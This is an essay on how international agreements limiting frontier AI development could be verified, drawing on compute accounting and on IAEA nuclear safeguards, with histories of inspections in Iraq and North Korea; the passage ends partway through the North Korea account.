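# International institutions for verifying AI development, and what nuclear inspection and shared physics laboratories teach about them

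## What a body that verifies AI development would have to check

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party to an agreement judge whether another is keeping it. States have done this for decades with nuclear material and missiles. For artificial intelligence, verification exists mainly in proposals for agreements under which governments would disclose or limit the development of the most capable AI systems, to avoid a costly arms race or accidents that cross borders. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that most of their measures are variants of the same few ideas. Nearly all the proposals start from the hardware because of how developers make a model.

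### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one requires specialised AI chips, usually tens of thousands of them, in a data centre that supplies power, cooling and fast links between the chips. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, software repeatedly feeds the model text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. The trained model consists of these weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. The developer then shapes the model's behaviour through smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning. Running the finished model for everyday use is called inference.

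In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues identify three inputs to AI development: data, algorithms, and computing power, or compute. They consider compute the easiest to govern. Chips are countable physical objects, and very few firms can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

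Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. This is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for other chips, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much performance from any chip. A real training run might get 40% of that speed, so 10,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

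### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

Suppose two states would each rather both hold back than both race. Each would do best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. If neither can see what the other does, each does better by racing whatever the other chooses, so both race. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. According to Harack and colleagues, two states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can both keep holding back, provided that each can detect cheating and respond to it.

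How good must the detection be? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a state that may arm in secret and a rival that watches from outside. In their model a deal without inspections can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. It depends on the chance λ that one period of secret arming succeeds, the gain G from being newly armed rather than back in a world without a deal, and the cost k of the attempt. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the value the deal saves both states by preventing an arms race or a war. The cheating state loses its share of S either when its new weapons become obvious or when its rival catches the attempt early, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future. If the gain from arming is large and the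 chance of being caught is small, the inequality fails, even though both states would benefit from the deal.

AI does badly on both counts, because its strategic value may be very high and, as Harack and colleagues note, most details of its development are invisible from outside. A satellite can show the rough scale of a data centre but not what the chips inside are computing.

### Three rules, and the evidence each would need

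An agreement might oblige each state to declare where its AI chips are, keep training runs below a limit, and test models before release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to verify commitments similar to all three.

A declaration of chips is the simplest to check. Inspectors would need a list of sites and quantities, access to count the chips, and cameras or repeat visits to make sure none leave. They would also need chip makers' production and sales records to compare with the list. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

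Verifying a limit on training requires much more, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a set size, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A data centre would log what its chips did, and inspectors would test the log, for instance by rerunning some of the recorded work. The operator would then have to show that too little chip time remained unexplained for a violation. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so under a limit of 10²⁵ the operator would have to account for about 92% of their time. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. If ten such data centres could pool their unexplained time, each would have to account for about 99%.

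Scher and Thiergart judge this rule difficult to verify and say most of the methods they review still need years of development. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires the chips to be switched off where no method gives enough assurance, and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

Before a model is released, inspectors would need proof that the model they are testing is the one the developer will deploy. The test would also have to protect the developer's secret weights and any test questions the inspectors may want to keep secret. A state can easily prove that its model has some ability by demonstrating it, but proving that the model lacks an ability is far harder, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages. A rule about release also doesn't cover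 models that a developer keeps for its own use.

### Correctness and completeness

A state can mislead in a declaration by listing something false, which makes the declaration incorrect, or by leaving something out, which makes it incomplete. The terms "correctness" and "completeness" are familiar from the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

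Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. If a state declares 8,000 chips in a certain hall, someone can go there and count them. No single visit can show that the declaration is complete, because finding no undeclared chips in one building leaves all the others unsearched.

The gap between the number of AI chips that exist and the number that have been located is already large. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier chips at 20.2 million. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a serious search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

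Larger hidden sites are easier to find. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. A facility a tenth of that size uses the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and that detection gets much harder below that. They concede that this figure rests on a single analysis of open sources and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to detect.

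A thousand H100s could reach a proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Reaching a proposed limit of 10²⁷ would take 100,000 H100s most of a year, and a site that large is difficult to hide. The stricter the limit, the more the agreement depends on finding small, undeclared sites.

Harack and colleagues point to a partial remedy. If the world's stock of chips is known and inspectors have accounted for most of it, a state can be hiding no more than the remainder. This works only if no factory makes chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret production of frontier chips is infeasible for now, and that once inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement begins. Much of the engineering work, however, deals with known clusters of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster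 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record a known cluster's data traffic and does not cover undeclared clusters.

### What reassures a rival may also inform it

More inspection raises the chance of catching a cheat, but Coe and Vaynman explain that states often refuse it because it can also reveal their military weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to reveal enough to detect cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

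The historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because it feared they would expose its weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure of Germany's compliance. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means.

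Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because adequate inspection is so hard to get. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary, it argues that uncertainty over a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical solutions matter only once both sides are open to a deal.

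How much an AI inspection risks exposing secrets depends on the rule being checked. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about visits to data centres, because a person walking through one sees the layout, the machines and the cables, which is roughly what the visit is meant to check. Military chips are an exception, since a full list of their locations could serve as a list of targets. Checking a limit on training or testing a model is more sensitive, because the evidence includes code, data and weights that a rival would want to steal. Engineers can wipe a computer's memory after an inspection, but the inspector would still remember what they saw. This is why so many technical proposals rely on an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

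### Who would do the checking

The technical literature mostly leaves open what form an international institution for verifying AI development should take. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether such an institution is desirable, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat institutional design as a separate line of research. There are four forms in past practice that it could follow.

In the simplest verification arrangement, each state sends its own inspectors to the other's sites, and the two governments take their complaints to a joint commission. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each side gets first-hand evidence from people it trusts, but must let its adversary's officials into its own sites.

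Two states can also set up a joint agency and staff it with inspectors from both countries, as Brazil and Argentina did for their nuclear programmes in 1991.

A body with many member states, such as the IAEA, has a permanent staff called an international secretariat. Harack and colleagues see most value in such a body when three or more states have to cooperate under complicated rules. The secretariat might inspect sites directly or, as in civil aviation, judge whether each government enforces common standards at home. An inspected state will tend to prefer the indirect method because it keeps foreigners further from its secrets, while its rivals will tend to prefer direct access.

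In a shared laboratory, such as the physics centre CERN near Geneva, states work together, and each learns what goes on because its own people take part. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information to see how the pooled resources are used. But a state learns nothing through membership about what its partners are doing inside their own countries.

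We can compare bodies as different as these by asking who employs the staff, who may refuse an inspector or a visit, who decides whether a rule was broken, and what stays secret.

An inspector who works for a rival state reports what they learn to that state, while one who works for an international secretariat owes confidentiality to the organisation. States may still doubt how well the organisation keeps secrets.

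A state can object to individual inspectors before any visit, through a procedure called designation in which the inspecting body proposes them by name. It can also insist on managed access, in which it covers equipment or restricts the inspectors' route. The hardest case is the special or challenge inspection, a visit outside the routine schedule prompted by a doubt or an accusation. An unlimited right to refuse these visits would prevent inspectors from checking on site whether a state has declared everything it should, but removing that right entirely would let rivals demand entry to places that have nothing to do with the agreement.

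Deciding whether there has been a breach takes judgement as well as evidence, and the people who collect the evidence need not be the ones who judge it. Secrecy also complicates this decision, because a government that learns of a hidden data centre from a spy may keep quiet rather than risk exposing the spy by showing the proof to an international body.

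## How the IAEA checks nuclear material that states declare

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s. Much of its work resembles an audit. A state tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them, and inspectors check whether this is true. The agency calls this system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections "safeguards".

### From the Statute to a comprehensive agreement

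The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, charged the agency with spreading peaceful nuclear energy while ensuring that its help served no military purpose. The agency could apply safeguards to what it had supplied or to whatever states asked it to cover. The early rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), therefore dealt with particular reactors and shipments. The IAEA later explained to its members that a government with such an agreement promised only that the specified items would not further any military purpose. The government could build another reactor without foreign help and keep inspectors out of it.

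The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153, sets out the procedures in a model agreement. Agreements of this type are called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

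Even a comprehensive agreement has gaps. The full procedures do not apply to mines and ore processing. A state may also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity, but the agency has no right to classified information about the military activity.

### The state's books and the inspectors' visits

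The state keeps the accounts of its nuclear material. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure what comes in, what goes out and what stays. Soon after the agreement takes effect, the state sends the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material. It then reports every change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. Operators keep their records for at least five years.

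The state must also describe the design of each facility before any nuclear material arrives there, including its capacity, layout and the route the material takes through it. The agency uses this information to choose where to take measurements and put cameras, and inspectors can visit to check that the building matches the drawings. To protect secrets, the IAEA's model agreement allows inspectors to study sensitive drawings on the state's own premises, without taking copies to Vienna. If one step of a process is a commercial secret, the state can also ask for a separate material balance area around it, so that inspectors account for the material by measuring what enters and leaves that step.

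Inspectors first make ad hoc inspections to check the state's initial report. They may go to any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. Once the agency and the state have settled the details for each facility, routine inspections begin, and inspectors may then see only the records and certain agreed "strategic points". They compare the state's reports with the operator's records, and those records with the material itself. Plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% get at least 24 hours' notice and most other facilities a week, though the agency may make some routine visits unannounced. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the plant's staff, and the state may send escorts as long as they don't cause delay.

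INFCIRC/153 also limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The maximum is 50 person-days a year for a reactor and 30 × √E person-days a year for a plutonium plant, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year could receive up to about 2,700 person-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day.

If the agency considers the state's information and explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which goes beyond these limits, and may ask to see places that are not on the agreed list. The state must agree to the inspection. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of 35 member states. The Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.

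### How much material matters, and how quickly

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the IAEA has to decide how large a loss matters. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, counting only the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in less enriched material.

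The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming it had built and tested everything else beforehand. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take about seven to ten days. Pure chemical compounds would take one to three weeks, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

The IAEA's estimates of how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon help determine how often inspectors need to return. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The agency estimates that a fully prepared state could finish the metal parts in less time than that. A limit on AI training would need similar estimates of what amount of computing is significant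 and how quickly a cheat could complete a forbidden run.

### What the accounts can show

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator takes stock and the inspectors check the result. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg instead of the expected 600 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors then need to work out whether anyone has taken plutonium.

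At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the accounts alone can't show whether any plutonium is missing. The plutonium moves through the plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to pipes and tanks, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an overall uncertainty of 1% for this type of plant. On 8,000 kg that is 80 kg, so a discrepancy of 10 kg is little evidence of a loss, and a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could pass as measurement error.

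More than 80 kg could go missing unnoticed, because the 1% is a standard deviation, a measure of typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would react only to a MUF above about 132 kg. If the state took 80 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would be about one in four. If it took a single significant quantity, the chance would rise from 5% to about 6%. The state would have to take about 263 kg for the chance to reach 95%.

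Taking stock more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. One per cent of a month's throughput is only about 7 kg, and if monthly accounts were that accurate, the same test would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about a third of the time. A state could instead take a little each month, so the agency also adds up the discrepancies over several periods.

Reactors are much easier to account for, because their fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. The MUF should be exactly zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Inspectors can count AI chips in the same way, but they have to estimate how much computing time went into each job, as they do with the amount of plutonium in a pipe. A data centre whose logs had a 10% margin of error could not prove that it had accounted for 92% of its chip time, the share needed in the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

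### Finding a defect by checking a sample

Even where items are countable, inspectors rarely have time to measure all of them. They check a random sample, and simple probability gives the chance of finding something wrong. Suppose d of the N containers in a store are defective. A container picked at random is sound with probability 1 − d/N. The chance that n such picks all turn out to be sound is (1 − d/N)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one defect is

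1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

A state that wants 8 kg of plutonium could empty four cans in a store of 1,000 that hold 2 kg each. Inspectors would need to check 173 cans, according to the formula, for an even chance of finding an empty one, and 748 for a 95% chance. These figures are too high because the formula allows for picking the same can twice. Inspectors who never repeat a can need to check 159 and 527 for the same chances.

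When inspectors check only a small part of a stock, their chance of finding a defective item for a given sample size depends on the fraction of items that are defective and hardly at all on the total. If 1% of the AI chips on a data centre's list were missing, an inspector who picked 299 chips at random from the list and looked for them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the list had 100,000 chips or a million.

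The state can respond by making each defect smaller, for example by removing 8 grams from each of the 1,000 cans. Every can would then be defective, but only by 0.4%, which a quick measurement would miss. The IAEA therefore plans for three sizes of defect: "gross" when all or most of the material is gone, "partial" when some fraction is missing, and "bias" when the shortfall is slight. Inspectors can test for gross defects with quick measurements on many items. For bias defects they need very precise measurements, often on samples that a laboratory dissolves and analyses.

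### Seals, cameras and dust

Once inspectors have measured nuclear material, they seal its container or storeroom to avoid measuring it again. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container or room, but it can't keep anyone out. Simple seals have a number and unique markings. Electronic ones monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log each time it opens. Cameras and radiation sensors monitor the places where material could leave, and with the state's agreement they can send encrypted data to the IAEA in Vienna.

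These devices cover the time when no inspector is present. A broken seal or a gap in a recording doesn't prove that anything is missing, since seals also break in accidents and emergencies. Inspectors have to measure the material to find out. The agency also has to make sure nobody has tampered with its equipment, so it tests devices for weaknesses before use and authenticates the data they send.

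Environmental samples can reveal activities that the state never declared. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean piece of cloth, and a laboratory searches it for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in one particle can show, for instance, that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state has declared. The agency has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and uses approved laboratories in member states. Stray particles could lead to a false accusation, so inspectors work in pairs, only one of them touches the cloth, and the team first takes samples from its own hands and clothes.

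AI inspectors would have nothing comparable, because a forbidden training run leaves no dust on the walls.

### The Additional Protocol

A state can account perfectly for the material it declares and still leave other material undeclared. The discovery of undeclared material and activities in the early 1990s, above all in Iraq, exposed this weakness in the checks. The agency started a reform programme in 1993 and in 1997 adopted a model Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement. Each state decides whether to conclude an Additional Protocol.

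A state with a protocol must declare much more than nuclear material. According to the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the list includes:

- nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material at all;
- the use of every building on a nuclear site;
- uranium mines;
- factories that make key parts, such as the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges;
- exports of specialised equipment;
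- plans for the nuclear fuel industry over the next ten years.

This gives inspectors more chances to notice that something is missing. For example, if one state reports selling equipment to another, the agency can ask the buyer to confirm the purchase. A register of AI chips could work the same way, with the seller's records used to check the buyer's.

The protocol also creates a new kind of visit, called complementary access. On a declared nuclear site, inspectors may ask to see any building to check for undeclared activity. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At research centres and factories away from nuclear sites, the agency may visit only to resolve a specific question or inconsistency, and must normally let the state explain first. It can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country.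 If the state cannot provide that access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for instance at a neighbouring location.

The agency may use these rights to make selective checks and follow up doubts, but not to check everything the state has declared "mechanistically or systematically".

If a state requests it, the state and the IAEA agree on managed access, which limits what inspectors can see in order to protect information that is commercially sensitive or could help someone build a weapon. The limits must still let inspectors establish with reasonable confidence that the place hides no undeclared nuclear activity. The protocol doesn't specify how much access that requires, so the state and the IAEA may have to negotiate it when inspectors arrive.

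### Judging the state as a whole

In the 1990s the IAEA decided how much to inspect mainly by the type of facility and the material there, regardless of the country. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) traces the system from its beginnings to the present "State-level concept", in which the analysis starts with the country.

The agency's analysts work out every technically plausible way a particular state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. For example, the state might divert spent fuel, secretly separate its plutonium at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden one. Inspectors then concentrate on the steps that matter most for that state. The inspection plan also takes account of six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting and its cooperation with the agency.

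In the early 2010s Russia and some other members objected that states with the same legal obligations could now face different levels of inspection. They feared that the agency would rely on subjective judgements, or on intelligence from a state's rivals. The IAEA says that its list of six factors is complete, that it assesses them objectively, and that it makes no assumptions about a state's intentions in its path analysis. It also told its Board that the concept gives neither states nor the agency any new rights or duties.

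These answers don't settle the complaint, because someone still has to judge how cooperative a state has been. Fixed rules would leave less room for bias, but most inspectors would then go to the countries with the most declared plants, and those aren't necessarily the countries with something to hide.

If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without a protocol, its conclusion covers only the material the state has declared. A table by JAEA, Japan's national nuclear research agency, breaks down the conclusions for 2024.

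| Agreements in force | States | The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with outdated terms for states with little material | 15 | None |
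| Specified items only (states outside the NPT) | 3 | The specified items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

Only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements received the conclusion that their declarations are complete as well as correct. The 15 states without a conclusion still use an old text that the Board decided in 2005 to replace. The IAEA says it can no longer draw conclusions for these states, given the limits on what it can verify there and the time that has passed.

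To support these conclusions, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The average was a little more than two per location, but plants with sensitive material get far more attention.

### Who employs, who may refuse, who decides and what stays secret

The inspectors are international civil servants who work under the agency's Director General. The Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government, including their own.

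A state can refuse an inspector. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It can also withdraw its consent later. Under the Additional Protocol, a state is taken to have accepted an inspector unless it objects within three months of being told that the Board has approved the official for that role. The state must also issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so the agency doesn't have to reveal its plans by applying for a visa before every trip. If a state refuses so many inspectors that the work suffers, the Director General can bring the matter before the Board.

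Refusing a visit is more serious, since a state has already accepted routine inspections in its agreement. But the agency cannot force entry. It can only report the refusal and leave its Board to respond.

The Board also decides whether a state has broken the rules. Under the IAEA's model agreement, it can act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without finding that the state has taken material for a weapon. This puts much of the burden of proof on the inspected state, but the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state cannot challenge the Board's finding through arbitration, although most other disputes about the agreement can go to three arbitrators.

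Governments decide how to respond to the evidence that IAEA inspectors supply. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance to a non-compliant state. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members, which are the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto them.

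Very little of that evidence becomes public. The agency may not share what it learns with other states, and it needs the consent of the states concerned to publish even summaries of the material under safeguards. The main exception is that the agency may give specific information to its Board when it needs to, and the Board's members may include a state's rivals. In ordinary years, other governments see the agency's conclusions and have to trust the work behind them.

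### The states that already have nuclear weapons

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* recounts that Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this in 1967, during the treaty's negotiation. They worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. To meet the objection, the United States offered to accept safeguards at its civil facilities, except those with direct significance for national security. It signed an agreement to do so in 1977, which took effect in 1980. The other four nuclear-weapon states have also made voluntary offers.

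Under a voluntary offer, the state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency checks only whether the state has withdrawn material from the inspected facilities in a way the agreement doesn't permit. In 2024 it based its conclusions for all five nuclear-weapon states on ten facilities in total.

The Additional Protocol is similarly flexible for these states, since each decides which of the protocol's measures would be useful on its territory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 784.4*, a company in the United States that learns of a request for complementary access can ask for a government advance team. The team helps it identify export-controlled technology and national-security information before the inspectors arrive.

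These inspections could never show that the five states were limiting their weapons, because they don't cover the weapons or the material inside them. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are among the five, and neither has ever had to give the IAEA a complete account of its nuclear material. An AI agreement modelled on INFCIRC/153 would require them to accept obligations that the NPT imposes only on other countries.

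## What happened when Iraq, North Korea and Iran hid activities or restricted access

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and the system failed in each for a different reason. In Iraq, inspectors missed a weapons programme until a war exposed it. In North Korea, they found within months that the state's declaration was wrong, but nobody made it open the sites where they could have settled the matter. In Iran, a special monitoring system worked well until the political deal behind it collapsed. Better inspectors and wider access would have helped in Iraq, but they would have done little about the weak response to North Korea or the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

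### Iraq's hidden programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and found none missing. In buildings on the same site that the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. According to *Timeline IRAQ* (Baute, 2004), loopholes in the traditional inspections let Iraq start this programme and keep it hidden for a decade.

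The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that the secret programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. After the invasion in August 1990, Iraq also planned to make one or two weapons more quickly, using the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, though perhaps too late. Counting declared fuel could not have revealed the larger secret programme.

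After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, while a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and helped the IAEA choose sites to inspect. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, so it had to accept inspections anywhere in the country, and the inspectors could destroy what they found. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, calls the mandate unprecedented.

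Iraq still tried to hide the programme. Its first declaration left out its plants for electromagnetic enrichment, a method that uses large magnets to bend beams of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve, so a collector can catch it separately. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq stripped this equipment from Tuwaitha and another site and moved it to new hiding places.

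In June 1991, inspectors followed overhead images from member states to an army barracks, where Iraqi officials refused to let them in. Days later, at Falluja, inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away while soldiers fired warning shots. The head of the IAEA went to Baghdad, Iraq promised full access, and on 7 July it admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It still denied that the Al Atheer complex was for developing nuclear weapons.

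By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of weapons-usable material, and it had removed all such material from the country. But it warned that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors search a whole country for things that are easy to hide. An AI inspectorate with the same powers would face this uncertainty when searching for small groups of chips.

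### American espionage through UNSCOM

UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General did not directly oversee it, one of his officials said in Reuters' *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors and kept paying them. It also relied on governments for information. More than 30 supplied intelligence in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane to take photographs for the inspectors.

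Iraq kept moving banned items before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began listening to the radios of the security forces that directed the concealment and also protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors carried commercial receivers into Iraq in 1996 and 1997. Couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

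American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intelligence that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, reported that the officials defended this to the press. They argued that UN resolutions had asked governments to help with intelligence, and that Iraq itself had given the same units both jobs.

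This defence does not cover a separate eavesdropping operation that became public in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the United States ran it without UNSCOM's knowledge, to collect information unrelated to the commission's task. The White House declined to comment. An American official told Gellman that the intelligence agencies had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Butler and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, said they had known nothing about the operation.

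The revelations damaged UNSCOM because they supported Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* counts them among the crises that shifted attention from Iraq's violations to the commission itself. UNSCOM never worked in Iraq again, partly because of the spying and partly because Iraq had already stopped cooperating, the United States and Britain had bombed it in December 1998, and the Security Council was divided over what to do next. When the Council created a successor in 1999, it required the inspectors to be UN employees.

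Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks, and their own searches later found no such programme either.

UNSCOM needed help from intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, and an AI inspectorate would probably need it too. A government can pass on a satellite image without learning anything from the inspectors. Letting a government supply or run the inspectors' equipment is much riskier, because a device that records a data centre's traffic to check the size of a training run might also be able to copy the model.

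### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May, and inspections began that month. The IAEA was under pressure to do better than it had in Iraq, and Time's *Bomb Brigades* described the agency as hoping to avoid a similar embarrassment.

North Korea said that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors took samples at its nuclear complex at Yongbyon to test this claim. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium that has already formed, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. After t years,

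americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

This ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, every sample should have shown about the same age. The samples instead indicated several separations over a few years. The plutonium also did not match the waste, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the results suggested undeclared plutonium. Inspectors could not tell from the results whether this was a few grams or several kilograms.

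Samples of the waste from earlier separations might have answered that question. American intelligence had identified two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to be storing it. The North Koreans had covered one of them with earth and landscaped it in 1992. They had earlier invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not. But when Hans Blix, the agency's head, asked to take samples at these two, North Korean officials told him that this would not be "normal" during such a visit, he said in a statement the IAEA published.

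On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access, the first time the agency had demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state. He supported the request by showing the Board of Governors, in a closed session, satellite images that the United States was willing to share. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

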